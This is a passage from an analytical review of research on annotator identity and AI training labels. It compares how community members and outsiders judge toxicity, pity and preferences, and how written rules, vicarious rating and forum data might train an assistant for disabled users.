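| Toxic | 0.986 (not significant) | 0.957 |
| Identity attack | 0.942 | 0.905 |
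| Insult | 1.066 | 0.930 |
| Profanity | 0.954 | 0.957 |
| Threat | 0.714 | 0.820 |

If LGBTQ raters had a 30% chance of calling a comment toxic, an odds ratio of 0.957 would give the control raters a 29.1% chance. Only the ratios for threats are far from 1, and threats were probably rare in these comments. If one pool saw a threat in 1% of comments, a ratio of 0.714 would mean the other saw one in 0.7%. With 382,500 sets of ratings, even a difference too small to matter will usually be statistically significant. Unlike the models for DICES, the regression also doesn't estimate a separate leaning for each rater, so a few strict raters could account for part of a gap.

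Chance also inflates the 12% figure. The difference between two averages of five ratings has a standard error of

s × √(2/5)

where s is the standard deviation of individual ratings of that comment. If s is 1 point, the standard error is 0.63, and two sets of five raters from the same pool would differ by a full point about 11% of the time. For a bland comment that everyone calls harmless, s is close to zero and this hardly ever happens, so the rate across all comments must be lower than 11%. Goyal and colleagues don't report what it was, so the share of the 12% that comes from identity is unknown.

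The researchers recommend having group members rate comments that mention the group, because 71% of the high-disagreement comments mentioned an identity, compared with about half of those on which the pools' averages were identical. But they had drawn about two thirds of all the comments from samples chosen to mention one of the two groups, so 71% may be little higher than the share in the whole set. Identical averages are also most likely on bland comments, which may mention identity less often. A link between mentions of identity and disagreement is plausible, but it is probably weaker than the gap between 71% and 50% suggests.

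Goyal and colleagues then trained three copies of BERT, a small language model, each on one pool's ratings. They scored each copy by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen toxic text above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

| Test set | Control ratings | LGBTQ ratings | African American ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
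| Synthetic sentences | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 |
| HateCheck, a set of hate speech tests | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
| Civil Comments, the source of the news comments | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 |

No pool of raters produced the best model on every test. The model trained on LGBTQ raters' labels scored highest on the synthetic sentences and HateCheck but lowest on the news comments, where the model trained on African American raters' labels scored highest. The test sets' gold labels didn't come from either group, so a model that had correctly learned a group's view could score lower because of it.

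Another check measured how well each model separated harmless sentences containing a particular identity word from toxic sentences without it. Compared with the control model, the LGBTQ model did better on "queer", "homosexual" and "muslim", and slightly better on "gay". The African American model also did better on "muslim", but worse on "gay" and "queer". A company can't assume that one marginalised group's labels will work for another, so it can't substitute a general "diverse" pool for disabled raters.

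### Missed harm and amplified harm

In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. They started with 2,520 machine-written statements about these groups from an earlier dataset, ToxiGen. They then had GPT-4o write friendly and hostile Reddit-style conversations around the statements, which added 4,302 posts for a total of 6,822. Three in-group and three out-group raters scored every post from 1 to 5, and a score above 3 counted as toxic. All 828 raters lived in the US and came from Prolific.

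Labels from members of the targeted group differed from outsiders' labels on 27.5% of the posts. Suvarna and colleagues call a disagreement "missed harm" when members label the post toxic and outsiders don't, and "amplified harm" when outsiders label it toxic and members don't.

Amplified harm was more common overall, especially for posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people, and its rate was also high for posts about Black people. Missed harm was more common for posts about Asian people, and the two were roughly balanced for posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people. Suvarna and colleagues suggest that Americans may have become particularly sensitive about some of these groups, so that outsiders overestimate the harm. That explanation would fit the pattern, but they didn't test it.

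Adding a conversation around each statement reduced disagreement for statements about Asian and Black people but increased it for the other six groups, mainly because outsiders missed more harm. It's hard to know how far this applies to real conversations, because models wrote both the statements and the conversations.

The two kinds of error would harm the invented company's users in different ways. If its crowdworkers miss harm, the assistant will keep telling users how inspiring they are. If they amplify harm, they may flag any frank mention of a wheelchair, and the assistant could learn to avoid the subject even when a user needs to know about ramps. If the company reports only how often its crowdworkers disagree with members, it won't know which problem it has.

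The 27.5% figure also needs a baseline, because two trios from the same group would sometimes disagree too. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) averages 0.36 across the eight groups, and 40% of the posts counted as toxic. If all raters came from one population with these same values, and the proportion who would object varied from post to post along a smooth curve (a beta distribution), two random trios would reach opposite majority verdicts on about 23% of posts. The true baseline is probably somewhat lower, because the agreement scores pool members with outsiders, and any real difference between them lowers alpha.

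So most of the 27.5% could be noise between small sets of raters. The direction of the errors is better evidence of a real difference, because noise can't easily explain it. If chance were the only cause, missed and amplified harm should be about equally common in every group, and they aren't. Statistical tests also found differences between in-group and out-group ratings, although these were small for Latino and Mexican people.

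The direction of the disagreement may differ in other data. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) found a mild tendency for raters to see more hate than outsiders do in posts against their own group, which is closer to outsiders missing harm. The tendency wasn't universal, but it was considerable among older people and Mormons. Disabled people aren't one of the eight groups in ModelCitizens, so the company would have to measure the direction itself.

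### Whether members' labels train a better model

Suvarna and colleagues also trained the same language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on different sets of labels and tested each version on 669 posts kept out of training.

| Labels used for training | Accuracy | Posts labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 64.3% | 430 |
| Out-group only | 72.3% | 484 |
| Both groups combined | 74.9% | 501 |
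| In-group only | 75.2% | 503 |

They conclude that in-group labels may be a more reliable signal, and that adding out-group labels dilutes it. The evidence for dilution is a gap of 0.3 percentage points, or about two posts out of 669. That gap is too small to be meaningful, and another training run could easily reverse it.

The gap between in-group and out-group labels is larger, at 19 posts, but still uncertain. A net gain of 19 would be statistically significant by the usual test only if the two models gave different answers on fewer than about 94 of the 669 posts. Suvarna and colleagues don't report that number.

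The choice of gold labels also favours the in-group model. In-group raters labelled the test set, so only the in-group model was tested on the kind of label it had trained on. This design would tend to put the in-group model ahead even if the two groups merely had different tastes and neither was better informed. Scoring both models against out-group labels as well would have shown how much of the gap comes from this advantage.

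There is still a good argument for using in-group labels as the standard, since it seems reasonable to let Muslims decide whether a post harms Muslims. But then the result shows that members' labels are better at reproducing members' labels, which is useful only to someone who already accepts members as the authority. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), a study of emotion in African American Vernacular English, also takes its reference labels only from in-group raters.

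Under that stand, outsiders' labels still worked fairly well. Training on them gained 8 points, compared with 10.9 for members' labels. The members' own standard is also noisy. On the same rough assumptions as before, three new raters would match the gold labels on only about 77% of posts, so a model at 75% may have little room left to improve. The in-group model also beat the original Llama on three other toxic language datasets, but Suvarna and colleagues report no scores there for the out-group model, so we can't tell from those results whether members' labels helped more than outsiders' labels would have.

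The wording of the question probably narrowed the gap. Every rater judged how toxic, offensive or harmful the comment was to the target community, so outsiders were already trying to take the group's view. This comes close to vicarious rating, in which a rater predicts how another group would judge something. The 27.5% disagreement remained even with this wording, and it might have been higher if outsiders had reported only what offended them personally. A company could easily copy the wording.

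### A standard that neither pool supplies

In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used labels from the people who wrote the posts as the gold labels. In total, 123 US social media users submitted 729 of their own posts and marked the emotions they had expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Three in-group raters, who shared the writer's age group, gender and race, then tried to identify those emotions, as did three out-group raters, who differed from the writer on at least two of these traits.

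The researchers scored both groups by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a rater's labels that are right with the share of the true labels that the rater finds. In-group raters scored 0.32 and out-group raters 0.28. The difference was statistically significant, and it can't come from in-group raters being scored against their own labels. But it was small compared with how much both groups missed. In-group raters found 29% of the emotions that the writers had marked, and out-group raters found 24%. Five language models from 2024 had an average F1 of 0.40.

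This standard measures emotion rather than offence, and it relies on the writer's intention, while a norm about pity concerns the effect on the reader. An assistant that produces a pitying sentence has no intention the company could ask about. But the company could adapt the design by asking disabled users to mark the answers that talked down to them in their own conversations, then testing which raters predict those marks better.

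### Outsiders with the group's own rules

None of these comparisons tests the company's second option, crowdworkers following the community's rules. The outsiders worked from the researchers' question or definition. To measure what a community's written rules add, a study would need outsiders to label the same texts with and without the rules, and would compare both sets of labels with members' labels. It would also need labels from a second group of members, because *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* and other work warn that comparing members with outsiders hides disagreement among members. If outsiders using the rules agreed with the first group of members as closely as the second group did, there would be little reason to pay for members' labels on that task.

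As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared community members' labels with those of outsiders applying the community's own rules, though several have done part of this. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) had in-group and out-group raters judge chatbot dialogues by the same rule, but the rule came from a company's safety policy. *Venire* (2024) had crowdworkers apply a Reddit forum's own written rule after practising on its moderators' real decisions. The purpose was to train a system that predicts disagreement between moderators, so the experiment wasn't designed to measure how closely outsiders' labels can match members' labels. In *CommunityBench* (2026), three hired raters compared pairs of answers by how well they fitted a written profile of a community, with instructions to set aside their personal biases. A profile describes what a community is like,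 which is less specific than a rule about what it won't accept.

Patton's students are probably the closest case to crowdworkers following a community's rules, because their training drew on what the residents knew. They still saw aggression less than a third as often as the residents did. But the study had no untrained students for comparison, so it can't show how much the training helped.

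## When the label is a choice between two answers

Most of the evidence so far comes from raters who judged one text at a time, usually for toxicity or safety. A preference comparison records only a difference between two answers, so when both break the same norm, it can leave out a violation that a safety label would record.

### When both answers break the rule

Suppose a user asks the invented company's assistant for a letter requesting a later start time at work. Answer A is a complete letter, followed by a remark about how brave the user is to keep working at all. Answer B has the same remark, but its letter never says what start time the user wants. A member of the organisation picks A because its letter is better. If the member had given each answer a safety label, she would have marked both as breaking the rule against pity.

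Say that an answer's score is its usefulness minus a penalty p for pity, and that A's usefulness is 2 and B's is 1. Then

score gap = (2 − p) − (1 − p) = 1

The penalty cancels out in the Bradley–Terry formula, so A again has a 73% chance of being chosen, whatever the value of p. If all 40 members labelled this pair, about 29 would pick A and 11 would pick B, the same split as if nobody minded the pity. Using more raters or better informed ones wouldn't help.

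| Who is pitied | Comparison | Safety labels |
|---|---|---|
| Only B pities the user | A is better | A passes, B breaks the rule |
| Both pity the user | A is better | Both break the rule |
| Neither pities the user | A is better | Both pass |

Safety labels have the opposite weakness, because they don't show which letter is more useful when both pass. The company could collect both kinds of label at once, or have raters score each answer separately and work out the comparisons from the scores. But *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that scoring answers one at a time and ranking them in pairs can give inconsistent results, so a comparison worked out from scores may not be the one a rater would have made.

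### What decides a comparison

A "tie" button doesn't solve the problem, because raters would press it both for two equally good answers and for two equally bad ones. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that preference datasets rarely even let raters say that they prefer neither answer.

When raters can choose a tie, they often do so on ethical questions. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the US and UK chat with two anonymous models at once, on any topic, and then compare them on five criteria. Ties made up 65% of the verdicts on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% of those on the overall winner. The models may have behaved equally well, or the conversations may not have raised ethical issues, since most were requests for information. People usually picked an overall winner without seeing an ethical difference,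 so they must have based most of these choices on something else.

One answer can also be good in some ways and bad in others. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 1,095 people in the US and Germany rated single answers to gender-related prompts on five separate scales. Of the answers rated emotionally aware, 33.5% were also rated stereotypically biased and 20.8% toxic. The answers came from a model without safety filtering, so the overlap may be smaller for a commercial assistant. But calling a user brave is still both warm and condescending, and a rater who notices both can't record that by choosing between two answers.

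A comparison doesn't record how strongly a rater feels, either. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) point out in *MixDPO* that standard training gives every choice the same weight, so many weak preferences can outweigh a few strong ones.

Raters may also prefer a harmful answer to an unhelpful one. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding which features of an answer raters reward. On LMArena, a public site where visitors vote between models' answers, the method showed that people tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Relabelling the harmful examples in that dataset corrected these votes and improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance.

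### PRISM: whose preferences choose the model

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of how preferences differ between people. In late 2023, the researchers recruited 1,500 English-speaking participants through Prolific. They were born in 75 countries, and the US and UK samples roughly matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. They chose the topics, but in about two thirds of the conversations the researchers encouraged them to raise their values or something controversial.

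Up to four models answered each opening message. The participant scored every answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", then continued the conversation with the highest-scoring model. The software stored each score as a number from 1 to 100. Nobody told participants what a good answer was, so this was descriptive labelling. The scores also show how strongly someone prefers an answer, though two people may give different scores to answers they like equally.

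The ranking of the models changed with who rated them and the topic. Llama 7B fell seven places among participants from Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven among those from Africa. Zephyr 7B did well on controversial topics but not in open conversation, and Claude 2 did the reverse. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because Kirk and colleagues found that rankings from random samples of 100 people were very noisy. Different groups also raised somewhat different topics, so a model could rank lower in one group because that group asked it harder questions. But religious and non-religious participants who asked whether God exists, in nearly identical words, still preferred different answers.

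Style also affected the scores. Longer answers, numbered lists and closing questions raised them. Phrases like "as an AI, I don't have personal opinions" lowered them, and refusals lowered them further. Together these features explained only 6% of the variation. The researchers had told the models to keep answers under about 50 words, which limited how much length could matter.

In the PRISM experiment most relevant to the invented company, Kirk and colleagues studied who should choose the model. They repeatedly drew a small group from the US or UK sample, found the model that the group rated highest, and measured how well it suited everyone else. Some groups were 10, 20, 50 or 100 people chosen at random. Others were 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 and over.

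Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that suited the population badly, and groups drawn from one demographic tended to leave outsiders worse off. In the US sample, 100 white people chose a better model for the population as a whole than 100 representative people did, but their choice left non-white people worse off, which an average across all users would not have shown. No model satisfied everyone. The most popular one in the US had a 45% chance of being a participant's top choice among the four on offer, compared with 25% by chance.

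The groups in this experiment chose between finished models that differed from one another in many ways. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of raters matters, but it doesn't show that adding members of a group to the rater pool would teach a model that group's norms.

### Community Alignment: how different the answers must be

Even the right raters can't express a preference if none of the answers satisfies it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want an answer that reflects their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model only produces secular answers, the first group will choose on some other basis, such as length.

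To see how common this is, the team, mostly at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts with four answers each. The researchers had selected three of the four to reflect different values. One contrast was between traditional values, such as religion and family authority, and secular ones. Another was between "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, and self-expression. People differed widely within every country, though the average differences between countries were small. But nearly all the English answers from 21 models leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and the answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

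The main analysis leaves out every choice of the fourth answer, a model's ordinary reply. Those made up 61% of choices in the US and 35% in India, so the ordinary reply was more popular than the 41% figure suggests, at least among Americans. When Zhang and colleagues included those choices, preferences shifted towards self-expression but remained spread between traditional and secular.

They then tested whether a model can learn a preference from answers that are too alike. A GPT-4o judge simulated a rater who always favours one value, choosing among answers to PRISM's prompts. They trained Llama models on these choices and measured how often the same judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's. A result of 50% means training had no effect by this measure. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B with direct preference optimisation.

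| Value the judge favoured | Ordinary answers, one model | Ordinary answers, 21 models | Deliberately varied answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

To get the varied answers, the researchers asked one model for four responses "that represent diverse values". These answers worked best in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, training method and model that the researchers tried. With ordinary answers, even a rater who applied one preference consistently taught the model little. This is strong evidence that more raters can't make up for answers that are too similar. The evidence that this instruction is the right solution is weaker, because the researchers tested it on only two broad contrasts in values.

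The invented company has a narrower version of the problem, because members can't vote against calling the user brave if every draft of the letter does it. Asking for "diverse values" might not remove the remark, so the company should generate pairs of drafts that differ only in whether they include it. To do that, it would need to know about the norm beforehand, which it can learn from the organisation's written rule even if members then judge by their own opinions.

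Zhang and colleagues used varied answers to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. About two thirds are in languages other than English. The instructions told raters to rely only on their own opinion and ignore what the company or other people might value, so they followed no external rubric. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where people disagree about the same answers. For 44% of the comparisons, raters also explained their choice in writing. An explanation can include an objection that the choice alone would not show, for instance if a member writes "A, but please stop calling me brave".

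### National samples and affected communities

Community Alignment samples national populations, not communities with their own norms. Zhang and colleagues could balance a subset of 2,215 raters by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education. Raters needed some English, and many over 55 needed help by video call to use the labelling software. The published breakdowns don't include disability. The instructions for generating the ready-made prompts also excluded physical health, mental health and civil rights, where norms about disability would most often come up. Raters could still raise these subjects in their own prompts.

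Few raters from any one minority would see the same answers. If one rater in ten were disabled, a prompt with ten randomly assigned raters would have one disabled rater on average, and 35% of such prompts would have none (0.9^10). PRISM has only one rater for each conversation, so it can't be used to separate a group's norm from one person's taste in any particular case.

The larger study by Petrova and colleagues has similar limits. It balanced participants by age, ethnicity and politics, and age divided them most. A model's rank among the 28 tested differed by an average of 2.8 places between an age group and the whole sample, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. That is useful to a company with customers of all ages, but participants rated whole models in ordinary conversation, and a group can agree with everyone else about the best model while objecting to one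 kind of sentence.

Averages can also hide a poor fit for small groups in these datasets. Imai and colleagues trained one model on PRISM and another on Community Alignment, and both models tended to reflect the choices of under-represented education groups less well than average.

A sample of the general public is a reasonable guide to what most people like in an answer. But for the invented company, even a perfectly representative national sample would be drawn from the wrong population, because all the assistant's users are disabled and most people in the sample would not be. The company could use such a sample to check that a change in tone doesn't make the letters worse, but not to decide what counts as pity.

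### Learning from what a community already accepts

A community with an online forum has left a record of its own behaviour, and a developer could try to learn its norms from that record without asking anyone to label anything. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, propose a way to do this:

1. Collect replies that the community has accepted, meaning that they stayed up and attracted votes or responses.
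2. Use a language model to turn each reply, and the post it answered, into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so they lie close together.
3. For a new post, find the 150 most similar past posts and take the replies to them.
4. Score each candidate reply by how closely those past replies crowd around it.
5. Treat the higher-scoring of two candidates as the preferred one, and train the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation.

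The score in step 4 is an average over the past replies:

density = average of exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here d is the distance from the candidate to a past reply, and σ sets how quickly that reply's influence fades with distance. A reply at distance σ contributes 0.61, and one at 3σ contributes 0.01. The candidate that most resembles what people have said in similar situations therefore wins.

Gerard and Volkova first checked the scores against votes in seven Reddit forums. The denser of two replies was also the more popular one in 57% to 72% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing and 65% to 80% for a reward model trained on people's preferences. The method did better when the vote was lopsided, and in most forums it came close to its best accuracy with a few hundred pairs of replies or fewer. But the pool of past replies in this test included both the more and the less popular ones, so the result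 shows that typical replies tend to be popular, which is weaker than showing that the method can detect what a community accepts.

They then trained models on posts from eating disorder support communities on three platforms and from Russian-language communities that document conflict. Three other language models judged the results for relevance and authenticity. They chose the new method over an unadapted model in 72% to 81% of comparisons, but chose it over a model trained to imitate the community's posts in only 54% to 58%. So most of the gain came from using the community's text at all. Experts in each field, but no members of the communities themselves, checked 200 examples, and their majority verdict matched the judging models' 78% of the time.

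The method also shares the main weakness of comparisons, since it always ranks one candidate above the other, even if both are bad. In one exchange about whether pharmacies can safely mix their own semaglutide, a weight-loss drug, the higher-scoring candidate was an irrelevant sentence about the keto diet.

The most serious objection, which Gerard and Volkova raise themselves, is that a community may accept things it doesn't endorse. Moderators, the platform's design and the most active members affect what survives, while silent readers and people who have left have no influence. Coordinated voting can distort the record, and a support forum may tolerate harmful advice. Gerard and Volkova therefore don't consider the method ready for deployment without governance and the community's consent, and they still want explicit human judgement for communities that are small, divided or changing quickly.

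The invented company has another problem, because a forum shows how members talk to each other. Disabled people may joke about their own conditions in ways they would hate from a company's assistant, and they may let a relative's pitying comment pass because arguing is tiring. A model trained on that forum could learn both habits.

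## Giving the community's written rules to outside raters

Disabled people can write rules for how they want a company's assistant to talk to them, whereas a forum only records how they talk to each other. The difficulty is writing rules that someone outside the community can apply.

### From a rule to a question

The invented company would work in this order:

1. Turn the rule into a question about a single answer. Add a definition, examples that break the rule, examples that don't, and a decision on each borderline case the organisation can think of.
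2. Train crowdworkers on answers that members have already labelled, and keep the ones who then label a fresh set well.
3. Run a pilot in which several crowdworkers label the same small batch.
4. Read the answers they split on, and find out which part of the instructions each person used.
5. Send every case that the rule doesn't settle back to the organisation, which decides it and amends the text.
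6. Have members label a sample of the answers without seeing the crowdworkers' labels, and compare the two sets.

The answer key in step 2 has to come from members. If the company's staff write it, the test selects crowdworkers who think like the staff. The company also shouldn't settle the cases in step 5 itself, because each decision adds to the norm.

Suppose raters using the first draft must decide whether an answer expresses pity, defined as sorrow about someone's disability. Five crowdworkers label 100 answers in the pilot. All five pass the railway answer, because calling someone inspiring expresses admiration, not sorrow. Three flag as pitying a benefit form that the assistant drafted, and two pass it. The draft includes the sentence "Most mornings I can't dress without help, and the pain leaves me in tears." But the user is supposed to describe her worst days on the form, and the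 sentence is written in her voice.

The crowdworkers disagree about the form, so the organisation can spot the problem with it from their labels. They agree about the railway answer, so members need to check some of the unanimous labels too to find the problem there. The organisation then revises the draft.

| | First draft | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does this answer express pity for a disabled person? | Does the assistant, in its own voice, treat the user's disability as sad, brave or inspiring? |
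| Definition | Sorrow about someone's disability | Sorrow, and also praise or surprise when a disabled person does something ordinary |
| Breaks the rule | "I'm so sorry you use a wheelchair" | The same, and "It's inspiring that you still travel" |
| Doesn't break it | No examples | "Book the ramp a day ahead"; an account of pain in a form written in the user's name |
| Borderline | No examples | "That sounds like a hard week" passes if the user has just said so; "Well done on the marathon" passes, because any runner might hear it |
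| Raters see | The answer | The user's message and the answer |

Suppose members label a random 200 of the 2,000 answers and flag 30. The crowdworkers flagged 21 of those 30, plus 12 that members had not flagged. By the members' standard, the crowdworkers missed 30% of the violations, and 36% of their flags were wrong. The 30% is a rough estimate because the sample contains only 30 violations, and the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%.

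### What detailed guidelines change

The best evidence that instructions matter is the experiment by Röttger and colleagues. They randomly assigned 60 raters to three groups of 20, and each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
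| The same question and detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The middle group's results show that the impersonal question had no effect by itself. There was also no systematic difference between the middle and first groups in which posts their raters disagreed on, which suggests that the middle group's raters fell back on their own views. If the company passed on the organisation's original eight-word rule unchanged, the labels would probably reflect the crowdworkers' own ideas about pity.

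Raw agreement and kappa together also imply that the less common of the two labels made up about 20% of all labels in the first group and 17% in the group with detailed guidelines. The guidelines therefore hardly changed how often raters used this label, but helped them agree more on which posts should get it.

The experiment can only show how consistent the raters were. Nobody compared their labels with those of the people the posts target, so we don't know whether the guidelines brought raters closer to any community's view or further from it. Hate speech is also a familiar idea, and guidelines may help less with a norm that most raters have never encountered. The experiment tested one set of guidelines as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the definitions or the examples produced the effect.

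### Judging the rule or checking its parts

The company might prefer to break the rule into simple checks, such as "Does the answer praise the user for an ordinary activity?", and count any "yes" as a violation. These checks sound more objective than asking whether the answer breaks the rule, and logically both methods should give the same result.

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested this with four invented rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a building's rules about dogs, and a comment policy for an online forum. Each rule prohibited three features, such as a dog being large. The researchers took 2,000 images or short texts for each rule, and 20 crowdworkers labelled every item in each of two conditions. In one, crowdworkers said whether each feature was present, without being told the rule, and the researchers counted any "yes" as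 a violation. In the other, crowdworkers read the rule, judged whether the item broke it, and ticked the features that justified their judgement. (Balagopalan and colleagues call the first condition "descriptive", but it didn't ask for raters' own views about what is acceptable.)

Feature labels produced more violations under all four rules. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. Counting any "yes" can inflate a total, as it did in DICES, but it can't fully explain these gaps, because crowdworkers who didn't know the rule also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often.

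Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation, because a false accusation could harm someone, unlike a wrong description of a photo. They didn't test this directly, but they ruled out some other explanations. The gap remained when crowdworkers in the feature condition learned what the labels were for, and asking about "compliance" instead of "violation" made no significant difference.

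The evidence is weakest for text. The two conditions differed significantly on 37.8% of individual meals but only 3.5% of individual comments, which is no more than chance could produce. The case for comments therefore rests on the average across all 2,000.

The researchers then trained classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on new items that people had judged by the rule. Classifiers trained on feature labels were less accurate and flagged too many items. On average, they lost about as much accuracy as classifiers do when 20% to 40% noise is added to their training labels, though results for comments varied a lot between training runs. The test favours the classifiers trained on rule judgements, because it uses the same kind of label. Balagopalan and colleagues defend that standard on the grounds that such a system is meant to reproduce people's judgements about violations.

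The invented company uses the members' labels as its standard instead, and either method could match them more closely. Crowdworkers who give the assistant the benefit of the doubt may pass the mild remarks that members object to, while separate checks may flag every "well done". The company could try both methods on answers that members have already labelled.

*Let Guidelines Guide You* (Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues, 2024) recommends something close to the feature condition. In its guideline-centred labelling, raters see a list of guidelines and choose the ones that apply to a text, without knowing which label each one leads to. A fixed table then converts the chosen guidelines into labels. This shows when two raters reach the same label for different reasons.

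They compared the new method with ordinary labelling, using four raters, 200 sentences from news articles, and twelve guidelines for telling subjective sentences from objective ones. The two raters who used the new method chose different guidelines for 115 sentences, but in 66 of those cases (57%) their choices led to the same label. Ordinary labelling would have recorded those 66 as agreement. The two raters who labelled in the ordinary way reported relying more and more on their own criteria, and looked at the guidelines mainly for hard sentences. The new method took about 150 minutes per 100 sentences, compared with 60 for ordinary labelling, and the two pairs agreed about equally well on the final labels. A study with two people per method can only illustrate the problem, but it does show that a good agreement score doesn't prove that raters are following the guidelines.

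Raters might also report more violations if the label is hidden, as they did in the feature condition. Ruggeri and colleagues object to asking for both the label and the guideline, because raters may decide first and look for a reason afterwards. But Balagopalan and colleagues found no significant difference between asking for the judgement before the features and after them. A reasonable compromise is to show crowdworkers the rule and ask for a judgement and the relevant clause, but only in the pilot and for disputed answers, where the extra time is worth it.

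### Why raters depart from the rule

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three reasons why raters disagree. They may have misunderstood the task, the policy may be ambiguous, or they may hold different values. Misunderstanding calls for better training, ambiguity for a clearer policy, and differing values for a decision about whose view counts.

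They try to distinguish these using only the labels, because asking raters for reasons is expensive and people often can't accurately report how they decided. A language model marks which of a long list of concepts each conversation contains, for instance "model asks a follow-up question". For each rater, the researchers then find the simple rule that best reproduces the rater's labels, such as "unsafe if A and B are both present, or if C is". In tests on five language models acting as raters, these rules matched between 71% and 83% of the labels.

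Applying the method to DICES-350 showed that some raters had called a conversation unsafe because the user said something harmful, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Some of the apparent sensitivity in DICES may come from this misunderstanding. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject without refusing, or asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. Google's experts had labelled these conversations safe, but the policy didn't clearly cover either case, so the raters' objections may have been reasonable. The method also found differences between age groups. When a user argued that the Earth is flat and the chatbot kindly steered the conversation to Mount Everest, millennial raters tended to call the reply unsafe and older raters tended to accept it. With only 350 conversations and so many concepts, some fitted rules will reflect chance, and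 the researchers warn against using them to predict what any individual will think.

For the invented company, four failures seem most likely.

When a rule doesn't cover a case, crowdworkers usually split on the label, citing different clauses or none. They can discover the gap this way, but they have no authority to decide the case, and rewriting the instructions won't help until somebody does. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disputes among Reddit's volunteer moderators, treats such disagreements as part of how a community sets precedents and reshapes its norms.

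Tacit knowledge is harder to notice, because crowdworkers who all lack it will agree with each other. Members may not realize they are using it, and so may leave it out of the rule. The company can detect the gap by comparing crowdworkers' labels with members' labels and looking for a consistent error in one direction, like the error Patton's students made about aggression. To fix it, the company can show members the items that crowdworkers got wrong and ask how they knew the right label.

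Raters' personal biases can affect their labels even when the rule is clear. In the STAR study, where everyone judged by the same rules, Weidinger and colleagues found that in-group raters marked 45% of dialogues about hate speech and stereotypes as violations, while out-group raters marked 30%. Röttger and colleagues cite earlier work in which targeted prompts reduced but didn't remove racial bias in hate speech labels, and they recommend a diverse pool of raters even when everyone has to apply one rule. The company can look for crowdworkers who are consistently stricter or more lenient than others on the same answers. If the whole pool shares a bias, the company can find it only by comparing the pool's labels with members' labels.

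The text may also omit who is speaking. The sentence about being in tears is part of a claim when the user says it, but pity when the assistant says it about her. A user might call herself a cripple but not want the assistant to repeat the word. Crowdworkers who see only the answer have to guess at this context. A quick test is to show a second group the user's message as well. If the second group's labels are closer to the members' labels, the missing context was at least part of the problem.

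### Asking outsiders to predict members' judgements

The company could also ask crowdworkers, without giving them a rule, "Would disabled people find this answer pitying?" This is vicarious rating, and it goes further than the question Suvarna and colleagues asked. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a way to break down disagreement, since it separates what raters think from what they believe others think.

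Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023), in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, tested how well people in US political groups predict what other groups find offensive. About 750 crowdworkers rated 2,310 YouTube comments on cable news videos. Of these, 1,110 were general, 600 mentioned abortion and 600 guns. Twenty people rated each comment, including at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six Independents. Raters said how offensive they found the comment and how offensive they thought people with other political identities would find it.

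The table gives the agreement (Cohen's kappa) between the group's own labels and the outsiders' labels, both when the outsiders gave their own opinions and when they made predictions.

| Outsiders and the group they predict | General: own opinion | General: prediction | Abortion: own opinion | Abortion: prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats on Republicans | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Independents on Republicans | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
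| Republicans on Democrats | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Independents on Democrats | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
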